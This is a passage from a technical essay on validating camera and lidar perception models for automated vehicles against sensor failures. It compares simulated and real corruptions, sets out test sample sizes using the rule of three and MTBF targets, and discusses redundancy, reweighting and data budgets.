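Here a₁ is a model's accuracy on the ordinary test, a₂ is its accuracy on the changed test, and β(a₁) is the accuracy that a standard model with the same a₁ reaches on the changed test. Robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to newly collected photographs. Larger and more varied training sets reduced the loss of accuracy on the new photographs, at best from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

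Safety engineers can draw only limited conclusions from the 0.24, because the new photographs differed in content and in how people had selected them, and the cameras presumably worked. The study is good evidence that coping with simulated noise does not make a model adaptable in general, but it provides little information about whether simulated noise resembles real noise.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models were all trained on the Cityscapes dataset, then tested on artificial corruptions of medium severity and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Averaged over all corruptions, the artificial and real scores had a correlation of 0.759, but the correlations for individual pairs of artificial and real conditions varied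 widely.

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The artificial snow did not look much like real snow, yet it had the highest correlation. Frost pictures laid over the image predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in overall, though not for every type. That conclusion is reasonable for choosing between models but too generous for a safety test. A correlation measures whether the models that do well on one test also do well on the other. If every model lost 10 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog, the scores would correlate perfectly, but the artificial test would still be dangerously easy. The 0.759 correlation also includes differences in the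 models' general quality, which Taori and colleagues removed, so the two correlations are not directly comparable.

A third experiment concerned training. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 images on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them with a real camera, varying the room light and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. They then further trained several versions of one classifier on different images and tested each version three times.

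| Images used for the further training | Accuracy on clean images | On simulated corruptions | On real captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With strong digital augmentation | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Half replaced with real captures | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Real captures and strong augmentation | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Strong digital augmentation raised the score on simulated corruptions by 6.4 points but slightly lowered the score on real captures, so a team that tested only on simulated corruptions would have concluded that it worked. Training on real captures raised the score on real captures by 6.2 points without lowering the score on clean images. Combining the two lowered the clean-image score by 1.8 points and did worse on real captures than training on real captures alone. The augmentation methods were general-purpose and not designed to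 imitate camera settings, so a careful simulation of a particular failure might have done better.

The camera in this experiment worked properly, and the training and test photographs were taken in the same room with the same kind of set-up, so some of the gain may come from getting used to how a photographed screen looks. This is a serious concern for any physical test. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) studied a successor to the dataset, made by photographing printed images. They reprinted 20 of the source images and photographed them in four set-ups that differed in print size and zoom. With automatic exposure, classifiers averaged 28 percent accuracy on the released photographs of these images and between 54 and 88 percent on the new ones. Enlarging the print alone raised accuracy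 by about 32 percentage points.

The set-up even changed which method looked best. A technique that chooses the exposure to suit the classifier beat automatic exposure by about 21 points on the released photographs, but automatic exposure was slightly ahead in all four new set-ups. The individual figures are rough, because there were only 20 images and the lighting did not exactly match the original, but the change is too large to dismiss. A laboratory that photographs scenes through wet lenses should also photograph them through dry ones in the same place, and count only the difference as the effect of the water.

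### Failures that were not in the training data

Even if the simulation is good, the model may have learned only the failures on the list. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues found an early example of this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). They trained networks to sort images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25 percent of the time. A network trained on a particular distortion did better on it than people did. But this didn't always carry over to similar distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on the first did no better than guessing on the second.

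Training on more distortions did not fix this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on all their distortions except one of these two kinds of noise. Both performed well on the distortions they had trained on but scored only 11 to 14 percent on the noise left out, while a network trained on that noise exceeded 70 percent. If networks can be this sensitive to the type of noise, the difference between fine grain and blotches in a processed image may matter too.

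Those networks are old, and the failure was not total for every kind of distortion. Three researchers at Facebook later found a pattern in when training carries over. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much an alteration changes the internal features of a trained network, and called two alterations similar if they change the features in the same way. The distance between a set of training alterations and a test corruption is that of the closest one:

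d = min ‖f(a) − f(c)‖, taken over all training alterations a,

where f(a) is the average change in the features that a causes and f(c) the average change that the corruption c causes. They trained on 512 combinations of ordinary alterations such as shifts and colour changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, a smaller distance went clearly with fewer errors (a rank correlation above 0.6). Blending shifted copies of an image, for example, helped with motion blur, because the result resembles blur even though no training image contained it.

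This is encouraging for failures similar to the simulated ones, but discouraging for others. The Facebook researchers built a second test from ten corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C but about as hard for a network with ordinary training. All the augmentation methods they tried did worse on it, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. One method, which adds noise in square patches, reduced errors by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.1 on the new corruptions. Another, which mixes several altered copies of each image, reduced them by 8.9 points on the old test and 5.3 on the new one. Broad augmentation seems to work better on new corruptions than narrow augmentation, probably because some part of it happens to resemble the new corruption.

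Augmentation remains a dominant approach to robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), so the question is still a live one. RAW-Bench gives a more recent answer for failures of the kind an FMEA lists. The researchers trained a detector on clean raw images, then with general augmentation (changes in brightness and colour, blur and noise), then on images with the same corruption as the test. The scores below are mean average precision in percent. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of the possible improvement that general augmentation achieved:

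share = (general − clean) / (specific − clean).

| Corruption in the test | Trained on clean images | With general augmentation | Trained on this corruption | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 57.9 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 81% |
| Defocus blur | 38.0 | 63.4 | 74.5 | 70% |
| Damaged image sensor | 80.6 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 48% |
| Snow | 36.3 | 50.3 | 78.7 | 33% |
| Fog | 54.7 | 61.1 | 78.5 | 27% |
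| Flare | 44.4 | 50.5 | 84.0 | 15% |
| Moiré patterns | 80.1 | 78.2 | 85.0 | Negative |

As expected, the general augmentation helped with blur, which it included. It helped little with flare, which is unlike anything it included, and made the detector slightly worse on moiré, the false stripes that appear when a camera photographs a fine pattern. It also lowered the score on clean images by 0.6 points. The flare score of 84.0 may be inflated in the same way as the Florence results, because RAW-Bench draws its flare from only ten patterns.

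The task also makes a large difference. The damaged image sensor did far more harm to a model that labels every pixel, lowering its score from 57.6 on clean images to 34.4. General augmentation raised the score only to 36.9, which is 11 percent of the possible improvement, while training on the damage itself raised it to 56.1. A team that relied on general augmentation instead of the FMEA row would have missed almost all the benefit.

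The paper tests simulated changes against real data in one case, using photographs taken in low light. The same augmentation improved scores on these photographs by 0 to 0.7 points, but the models had already trained on 1,800 real low-light photographs, so there was less left to gain. Simulation is most useful when real examples are missing, but then nobody can check it against real data.

Critics of long failure lists could argue for larger models instead. In the tests by Baek and colleagues, a standard network with 26 million parameters averaged 50.2 percent across the manual camera settings, while a model with 1.1 billion parameters and much more varied training data averaged 79.6 percent. The large model had not been given a list of camera settings, but it still scored about 15 points lower than on the original images. The two models also differed in size, training method and data, so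 the experiment cannot show which difference helped. A model that large may also be too slow for a car.

### Missing and corrupted sensors

Many cars with both cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, merge the two kinds of data into an overhead map of the surroundings and detect objects in it. Losing a sensor leaves a gap in the map.

The usual remedy is sensor dropout, in which software removes a sensor's data from randomly chosen training examples so that the model cannot depend on always having every sensor. If the camera and the lidar each drop out independently in 15 percent of examples, 72 percent keep both sensors, 26 percent keep one and about 2 percent have neither. A developer would normally exclude the examples with neither, because the model can learn nothing about the scene from them.

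*MambaFusion* (2026) reports on a detector trained with a dropout probability of 0.15. The table compares the detector's scores after it loses one sensor with its scores when both work. The nuScenes detection score combines mean average precision with errors in properties such as position and size.

| Sensor lost | Mean average precision kept | nuScenes detection score kept |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 85.2% | 87.9% |
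| Lidar | 67.3% | 79.7% |

The paper's figures don't fully support its conclusion that the system stays functional and preserves "essential safety margins". Without lidar, the detector loses a third of its precision score, and because that score is an average over all objects, it doesn't show whether the detector misses distant lorries or pedestrians close to the car. The percentages also don't show how much training with dropout reduces performance when all sensors work, because they take the same detector's normal performance as 100 percent. If dropout lowered that performance from 70 to 67, for instance, the percentages kept could be just as high. To measure the reduction, a developer has to train a second detector without dropout and compare the two on intact data.

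*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) also reports heavy dependence on lidar, in tests that covered one sensor at a time on a well-known camera and lidar system. Clean lidar data largely made up for a covered camera, but covering the lidar hurt detection, especially of distant objects. An FMEA for a car with this kind of system should probably rate a blocked lidar window as more severe than a blocked camera for detecting objects, and less severe for reading traffic lights.

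Other tests remove only part of the input. *MambaFusion* (2025), a different system of the same name, went through three tests that researchers commonly use: the front camera is missing, only the front camera is left, or the camera and lidar data come from different moments. When the vehicle is travelling at 72 kilometres per hour, a delay of a tenth of a second shifts a stationary object by 2 metres between the two sensors, and a car approaching at the same speed by 4 metres. The paper reports that its system handled the time difference particularly well compared with others.

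Missing and delayed data are the easiest failures to simulate faithfully. If the car's software replaces a lost camera image with a blank one, developers can put the same blank image in the training data. The simulation is wrong only if the placeholders differ, for example if training uses zeros and the car repeats the last good frame.

It is harder to prepare a model for a sensor that delivers wrong data than for one that delivers none. In the earlier example of two pressure sensors, dropout would teach a model to use the second when the first is absent, but not what to do when the first reads 10 bar too high. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) addresses both cases with an added module that combines camera and lidar data even if one of them is missing or corrupted. The paper reports better results than existing methods of the same kind across a wide range of corruptions on MultiCorrupt, a benchmark of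 corrupted camera and lidar data.

Simulated lidar faults need the same scrutiny as simulated scratches. If a parked car returns 40 laser points, deleting half of all points at random leaves about 20, enough to make out its shape. Mud on the lidar's window blocks one direction completely, so all 40 points vanish while the rest of the scene stays intact. Both faults count as a loss of points, but a model trained on random deletion has not been trained on blockages like the mud. Simulated radar faults can also differ from real ones. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) presents a simulator of camera and radar failures and a small model that grades how degraded the data is. The model was trained on 5 of the 1,000 scenes in the nuScenes dataset, with severity labels from the simulator, so its grading would need a separate check on a radar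 that is really failing.

### Which failures simulate well

The evidence supports different degrees of trust for different output effects. The ranking below combines the results above with what the physics suggests.

| Output effect | Trust in simulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, frozen or delayed data; constant offset | High | Software can reproduce the altered data exactly |
| Noise, dead pixels, damaged rows | Fairly high in raw data, low on finished images | The defect is simple, but processing changes it |
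| Defocus and motion blur | Moderate | The optics are well understood; the blur depends on distance and movement |
| Dirt and ice | Moderate with many real patterns, low with a few | Shape and position vary greatly |
| Condensation, scratches and flare | Low for fixed overlays | The effect depends on every light source in the scene |
| Fog (environmental degradation) | Low for simple versions | The correlation with real fog was only 0.349 |

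For most rows, there is no direct proof that simulated failures prepare a model for real ones. Baek and colleagues used a healthy camera, Agnihotri and colleagues studied weather and darkness, and RAW-Bench simulated its damaged image sensor in software. None of them trained a model on simulated damage and then tested it with a camera that had a worn seal or a scratched lens. A manufacturer could run this test with cameras returned from service, which have aged in ways that are hard to reproduce with sandpaper.

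### A test with failures held out

Mintun and colleagues argue that developers should hold out types of corruption as well as images, because there are so few types that a method can easily fit them all.

| Test | What developers keep out of training | What a poor result means |
|---|---|---|
| New patterns | Some of the droplet, dirt or scratch patterns | The model has learned the pictures and not the effect |
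| New failures | A whole group of similar output effects | Training on the list does not carry over to unlisted failures |
| Real failures | All recordings from physically degraded sensors | The simulation is unrealistic |

The groups in the second test have to be broad, because if developers hold out motion blur but train on defocus blur, the result will look better than it should. A camera team might use five groups: blur, noise and damaged pixels, changes of brightness and colour, obstructions such as dirt and ice, and scattered light from condensation, scratches and flare. It would train one model on clean images, one on all five groups, and five that each leave out a different group. Each model should get the same number of weight updates, a control the Florence study lacked.

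For each group, the team can then calculate what share of the possible improvement the model achieved without training on that group, as in the comparison of general and specific training above. Suppose the clean model finds 40 percent of pedestrians through scattered light, the model trained on everything finds 80 percent, and the model trained on the other four groups finds 46 percent. The last model gained 6 of a possible 40 percentage points, a share of 15 percent. The team should then assume that the model will also fail on an unlisted kind of scattered light, and rely on a failure detector or another sensor to catch it. A share of 80 percent would justify more confidence, though only for failures about as unfamiliar as the group left out. The model trained on everything must also perform nearly as well as the clean model on clean images.

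A failure detector also needs to be tested on kinds of degradation left out of its training, one kind at a time. A detector trained on twelve kinds may recognise all of them but classify a thirteenth as healthy.

The healthy sensor that supplies labels for the test on real failures also helps separate the effects of the damage from those of the test site. The test needs several damaged units, because 30,000 frames from one scratched camera show only one set of scratches. Independent testers should withhold at least one group of failures and some of the degraded sensors until the model is final, as with the verification set in AMLAS.

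## How much data a rare failure needs

Some failures are so rare that no fleet will record enough of them. Suppose a hardware failure occurs at a rate of 100 per billion hours (100 FIT), and a company drives 1,000 vehicles for 3,000 hours a year each. The fleet covers 3 million hours a year, so the company can expect 0.3 failures a year, and collecting 300 real examples would take 1,000 years. A manufacturer with a million private cars, each driven 400 hours a year, could expect to collect 40 examples a year, but only if the cars detected every failure and sent in the recordings.

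Dirt and condensation are common by comparison. If they reduce image contrast for 10 percent of driving time, the fleet of 1,000 vehicles will record 300,000 hours of degraded images a year. Images of a common failure can sometimes serve as examples of a rare one. Haze from a worn seal may look much like the haze of a cold morning, although moisture trapped inside the housing will probably take longer to dry.

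Published failure rates for particular sensor faults are scarce. Ceccarelli and Secci had no reference data for credible ratings of their 26 camera failures. Berk, Schubert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Audi point out in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2018) that the numbers in early analyses such as an FMEA mostly come from expert judgement. Public recordings don't supply these rates either. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues found in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that datasets on difficult driving conditions mainly cover weather and underrepresent hardware, calibration, firmware and combined faults. They have released software that injects 94 kinds of fault into camera, lidar and radar data at four severity levels. A team can use it to generate examples of a fault, but still has to find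 out how often the fault occurs.

### The rule of three

A technician can wet a lens on purpose, so a team can run a test without waiting for failures to happen. The number of examples needed then depends on the error rate the team wants to rule out.

Suppose a model gets a share p of examples wrong. The probability that it makes no mistake in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below p, the team needs a test so long that a model with error rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through it without a mistake:

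(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

If a model makes no errors in 300 independent examples, the team can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. This is known as the rule of three.

The condensation requirement did not specify N_test. Each test sequence either passes or fails, so 300 sequences without a failure would show that the model fails in fewer than 1 percent of such sequences. The grid of haze, light and distance has 36 cells, so it needs 36 × 300 = 10,800 sequences. Thirteen output effects with grids of the same size would need 140,400. Raising the limit to 5 percent would reduce the number per cell to 60 and the total to 28,080.

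A test that allows no failures is also hard for a good model to pass. A model that fails in only 0.1 percent of sequences has a 74 percent chance of passing one cell, but practically no chance of passing all 36, because it will fail about 11 of the 10,800 sequences. Similarly, Berk and colleagues note that a system will probably get through the minimum road test without an accident only if it is much safer than the target. A longer test that allows a few failures fixes this. The table keeps the limit at 1 percent and the confidence at 95 percent for each cell.

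| Failures allowed per cell | Sequences per cell | Chance that the good model passes one cell | Chance that it passes all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 74% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 475 | 92% | 4% |
| 2 | 630 | 97% | 38% |
| 3 | 775 | 99% | 74% |

With three failures allowed, condensation alone needs 27,900 sequences. The team must choose the number of allowed failures before testing. If it extends the test each time the model fails, the confidence is no longer 95 percent.

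### Why 300 frames are not 300 examples

A camera running at 30 frames per second records 300 frames in ten seconds, but they show the same pedestrian through the same droplets. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues distinguish two reasons why successive measurements are not independent. Low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object can cause errors for a few seconds in a row. Weather lasts for minutes or hours and changes how often such runs of errors begin.

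A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If a test has n frames in groups of m, and errors within a group have a correlation r, the effective number of examples is

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)·r].

If 300 frames are split evenly across 10 recordings, with a correlation of 0.9 within each recording, the effective sample size is 300/(1 + 29 × 0.9), or about 11. An error-free test with 11 independent examples can only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 24 percent.

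Altered copies have the same weakness. Three hundred hazy versions of one photograph test many kinds of haze but only on one person in one coat, and one haze picture laid over 300 photographs tests only one pattern of droplets. For the condensation test, the team should count a sequence as new only if the pedestrian, the wetting of the lens and the day are all different. The sequences should also come from many cameras.

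### From a target for the whole car to a limit for the model

The 1 percent limit above was arbitrary. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Intel and Mobileye, derives an allowed error rate from a target mean time between failures (MTBF) for the whole vehicle, where a failure is a collision.

They start with the accident rate of human drivers. German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 kilometres per hour, that is about one such accident every 130,000 hours. Since an automated car should be safer, they consider a target of one per million hours.

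A missed vehicle leads to a collision only in certain situations, for example when the car ahead is braking. From drone recordings of German motorways, Oboril and colleagues estimate that cars are in such situations 19.9 percent of the time. If errors and situations are independent, the collision rate is the product of the two:

collisions per hour = severe misses per hour × 0.199.

A target of 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour therefore allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ severe misses per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. The calculation covers only cars following each other on a motorway.

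To demonstrate the model in the other direction, Oboril and colleagues tested a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. They found three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total and calculated a collision about every 0.4 hours. The detector was an academic one, and they assumed every missed vehicle was standing still, so the figure does not estimate the collision rate of a real product. They also counted each frame as a separate error. Counting three events instead would give a collision about every 2.3 hours, so the result depends heavily on treating neighbouring frames as independent. They plan to include the duration of errors in later work.

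The same reasoning can be extended to a sensor failure, with a surprising result. Suppose the worn seal fails at 100 FIT and the haze lasts for 50 hours of driving before a workshop repairs it. Cars then drive with this haze for 10⁻⁷ × 50 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the time. If the team allots a tenth of the allowed misses to this failure, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving, the model may make

5 × 10⁻⁷ / (5 × 10⁻⁶) = 0.1 severe misses per hour of haze.

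By the rule of three, 30 independent hours of hazy driving without a severe miss would be enough. If ordinary condensation affected 1 percent of driving time and had the same allotment, its limit would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses per hour of driving with condensation, and testing it would take 60,000 such hours. A rare failure can require less testing than a common one because it contributes less to the total risk.

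However, the result depends heavily on the failure rate and the repair time. If nobody notices the haze for 2,000 hours, the limit falls to 0.0025 misses per hour and the test grows to 1,200 hours. If the failure rate is also ten times higher than the experts thought, the test grows to 12,000 hours. The few people in cars with hazy lenses also face a much higher risk than the fleet average. The team should therefore keep a minimum standard for every cell, however rare the failure.

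### What redundant sensors can save

Directly proving that one sensor has a very low error rate is hardly feasible. In their 2017 case study, Berk and colleagues calculate that it takes 19.2 million error-free hours to show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. The rule of three would require 30 million. Their figure is lower because their Bayesian method starts by giving more weight to very low rates.

With three identical sensors and a majority vote, the system makes an error only when at least two sensors make one at the same moment. If their errors are independent, each sensor may make one error every 20 hours, and an error-free test of 40 hours is enough to show that a sensor meets this limit. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) applies a similar argument to a target of 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures. It requires 10,000 hours between failures from the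 cameras and 10,000 from the radar and lidar together.

The weak point is the assumption that sensors make errors independently. If three sensors each make one error in 10 million hours, a correlation of only 10⁻⁵ makes the system's error rate about 7 million times higher than it would be with independent errors. Measuring such a low correlation takes more test driving, and Berk and colleagues leave open how much. Training separate models doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) found that networks for the same task can make correlated errors even when their training data and architectures differ.

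A failed sensor also removes the redundancy that makes the short test possible. Berk and colleagues (2018) consider a target of 10⁻⁹ missed objects per hour for three sensors, two of which must confirm each object. If errors are independent, each sensor may then miss about 1.5 × 10⁻³ objects per hour. They note that dirt on a lidar can temporarily reduce the number of working sensors. If the remaining two must still agree, the system misses an object whenever either sensor does, and the rate rises to 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, 3 million times the target. Hours with a blocked sensor therefore need either their own limit and test or a different voting rule.

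### Estimating error rates without labels

Redundant sensors can also help a team measure errors in unlabelled recordings. Berk, Schubert and colleagues introduced a method that needs no separate record of the truth in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (2019). As their 2018 overview explains, each sensor reports at each moment whether there is an object in a chosen area. The software counts how often each combination of reports occurs, then looks for the detection and false-alarm probabilities that best explain the counts.

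Three sensors that each answer yes or no can give 2³ = 8 combinations of answers. The shares of moments with each combination add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers. If the sensors' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: a detection probability and a false-alarm probability for each sensor, and the share of moments when an object is present. Three sensors are therefore just enough to estimate the unknowns, but leave no information to check whether the errors are independent. When all three miss the same pedestrian, their answers are the same as for an empty road.

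The method has had mixed results on real data. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) found that the method's estimates for five sensors matched labelled recordings only to the order of magnitude. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Waymo's driving data and could get close estimates, but the results were sensitive to the settings.

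That is too imprecise for approving a car, but it may be good enough for finding examples. If one camera's estimated detection rate falls from 95 to 70 percent over several months while the other sensors stay the same, the camera is worth inspecting. Its recordings may contain a slowly developing haze that the built-in checks missed.

### Training quantity and learning curves

The rule of three gives no guidance on how many failures to train on. Developers can measure that need with a learning curve, by training the same model on increasing amounts of data and recording its errors on the validation set. A common form for the curve is

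e(n) = a + b/nᶜ,

where e(n) is the error rate after training on n examples, a is the error that remains however many there are, and b and c describe how quickly the rest disappears. Suppose the curve for level 2 haze has a = 0.08, b = 3 and c = 0.5. The model then misses 38 percent of pedestrians after training on 100 sequences, 23 percent after 400 and 15.5 percent after 1,600. It reaches the limit of 20 percent at 625. If a were 0.25, no number of sequences would be enough, and the team would need a better model, another sensor or a rule that the car should refuse the image.

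Each output effect needs its own curve, and the team has to decide what to count, such as frames or cameras. If the team only adds frames from the same five cameras, the curve may flatten early even though a sixth camera would still reduce the error.

### When failures are over-represented

Training sets that include failures usually contain far more of them than the road does. Suppose they make up 10 percent of the training data but only 0.001 percent of the frames in use. Developers can restore the real proportions by giving each example in condition c the weight

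w(c) = share of c in use / share of c in training.

A failed image then has a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, and a healthy one a weight of 0.99999/0.9 = 1.11. In a dataset of 100,000 images, the 10,000 failures would have a total weight of 1 and the 90,000 healthy images a total weight of 99,999, so the failures would have almost no effect on training. If a mistake on a failed image is 1,000 times as harmful as one on a healthy image, the failed image's weight can be raised to 0.1 so that the failures still affect training.

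Without any weights, the model may overestimate how often its sensor has failed. Suppose a failed camera is nine times as likely as a healthy one to produce a certain slightly hazy image. In the training data, the odds that the camera has failed are 9 × 10/90 = 1, so a well-trained model gives a probability of 50 percent. On the road, the odds are about 9 × 0.00001, and the correct probability is 0.009 percent. A car that acted on the first figure would repeatedly slow down for mist. Developers can leave failures over-represented in training and correct the odds afterwards, but they need to know the real failure rate, and the training images from failed cameras must resemble those on the road.

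Test scores have the same problem. If the model gets wrong 1 percent of healthy images and 20 percent of failed ones, a test set with 10 percent failures gives an error rate of 2.9 percent. Weighting the results to match real use gives 1.0002 percent, so the failures barely affect the score. The team should report the two groups separately and use the weighted figure only to estimate total risk. Oboril and colleagues similarly warn that augmentation can over-represent the worst cases, and suggest calculating the augmented cases in a separate branch with their own probability.

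### Labels for images that people cannot read

In the condensation requirement, the boxes for hazy images come from a dry second camera, whose pictures do not exactly match the hazy ones. If the cameras are 20 centimetres apart, a pedestrian half a metre wide shifts sideways by two-fifths of her width. That fraction is the same at any distance, but the shift in the image shrinks as she gets farther away, along with her width. The software needs her distance, perhaps from a lidar, to calculate the shift and put the box in the right place.

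Timing matters even more in bends. If the camera's focal length is 1,500 pixels and the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, a delay of one frame, a thirtieth of a second, moves the image by about 17 pixels. A pedestrian at 75 metres is 10 pixels wide, so the box would miss her completely. The cameras therefore need a common trigger. For scenes with dummies and parked cars, the team can avoid both problems by taking photographs with one camera before and after wetting the lens.

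The clean recording shows that a pedestrian is there, but not whether she is still visible through the haze. Annotators can add a second label after looking at the hazy image alone. If none of several annotators finds her, the team may decide that the correct response is refusal. It should check that decision against the model's results, since a network can sometimes use faint differences in brightness that people overlook. Thick fog affects both cameras, so a clean camera doesn't help there. Berk and colleagues write that road tests usually get their ground truth from very good reference sensors and some hand labelling, and they consider this approach expensive.

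### Severity, combinations and ageing

Nobody knows in advance how bad a rare failure can get. If a workshop has examined 20 randomly chosen cameras with worn seals, the chance that the next one is worse than all of them is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. To be 95 percent confident that no more than 5 percent of such cameras are worse than the worst one examined, the team needs to examine about 60. Returned cameras are not a random sample, because owners may not notice mild haze. Until enough cameras have been returned, the team can use climate-chamber tests to push the seal beyond the expected range.

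Combined failures multiply the number of cases. Possenti and colleagues give them their own category, "synergistic faults", and report that earlier work considered them only marginally. With 13 output effects there are 78 pairs, which would add 23,400 examples to the test at 300 each. Estimating how often each pair occurs can reduce that number. If two unrelated hardware failures are each present 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the time, they coincide for about a quarter of a second a year across the fleet of 1,000 vehicles. But if it rains for 15 percent of driving time, it will be raining for at least 15 percent of the time a lens is hazy, and probably more if damp weather causes the haze. A rare failure combined with a common condition should therefore take priority over two rare failures, unless one cause, such as water in a shared housing, can produce both.

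Old data also becomes less useful as the hardware changes. A new camera may have a different coating, and a five-year-old one may have scratches that no camera had when the team made its recordings. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, even a software update means restarting the validation. With 10,800 sequences per effect, restarting for every change would be impractical. The team could more realistically repeat a sample of the cells on the new camera, starting with the ones the model only just passed, and repeat the rest if the results differ. It should also store the camera's age and version with every recording.

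### Choosing what to cover

A team with a limited budget can rank failures by how much harm each recording day would prevent:

benefit per day = share of driving time × (misses per hour before training − misses per hour after) / recording days.

The following values are invented and count severe misses by the camera alone, before any help from other sensors.

| Failure | Share of driving time | Misses per affected hour, before and after | Misses prevented per million hours of driving | Recording days | Prevented per day |
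|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning condensation | 1% | 0.01 and 0.002 | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Haze from a worn seal | 0.0005% | 2 and 0.1 | 9.5 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Exposure stuck too dark | 0.00001% | 20 and 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The worn seal ranks high because the team can reuse many of the condensation recordings for it. If its true failure rate is ten times higher than estimated, it ranks far above morning condensation. The team should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible rates, and look for better estimates only where the order changes.

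This ranking can push a very rare but deadly failure to the bottom. To guard against this, the team can reserve part of the budget for failures with a severity of 9 or 10 that the built-in checks usually miss. For other failures, it can reduce the number of recordings in several ways. It can test only the 12 cells that cover every pair of conditions, which cuts the number of sequences for condensation from 10,800 to 3,600 but may miss a problem that needs three conditions at once. It can accept a limit of 5 percent where a mistake does little harm. It can also exclude a failure from the operating domain and leave it to a failure detector. Simulated examples can fill some of the remaining cells, as far as the team trusts the simulation for that effect.

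The rows that receive no data need a written entry, or a later team won't be able to tell whether the data was left out on purpose or by mistake. An entry for the bright lines that a lidar's laser can leave on an image sensor might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| FMEA row | C-21, laser damage to the image sensor; severity 8 |
| Data | No training examples; 60 simulated test images |
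| Reason | No damaged cameras available; estimated at 1 to 50 FIT |
| Source of the estimate | Two engineers at the camera supplier; no field data |
| Handled by | Check for lines that stay fixed in the image; radar as fallback |
| Not known | Whether the check detects faint lines at night |
| Accepted by | Safety manager, with date |
| Reopen if | A workshop reports a case, the camera changes or lidars become more powerful |

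The range of 1 to 50 FIT is more useful than a single number because it shows how little the engineers know about the failure rate. In the fleet of 1,000 vehicles, 1 FIT means one case in 333 years, and 50 FIT means one in less than seven. At 50 FIT, the company could well see a case while the cars are still in service, so its workshops should know to keep the damaged camera and send it to the data team.
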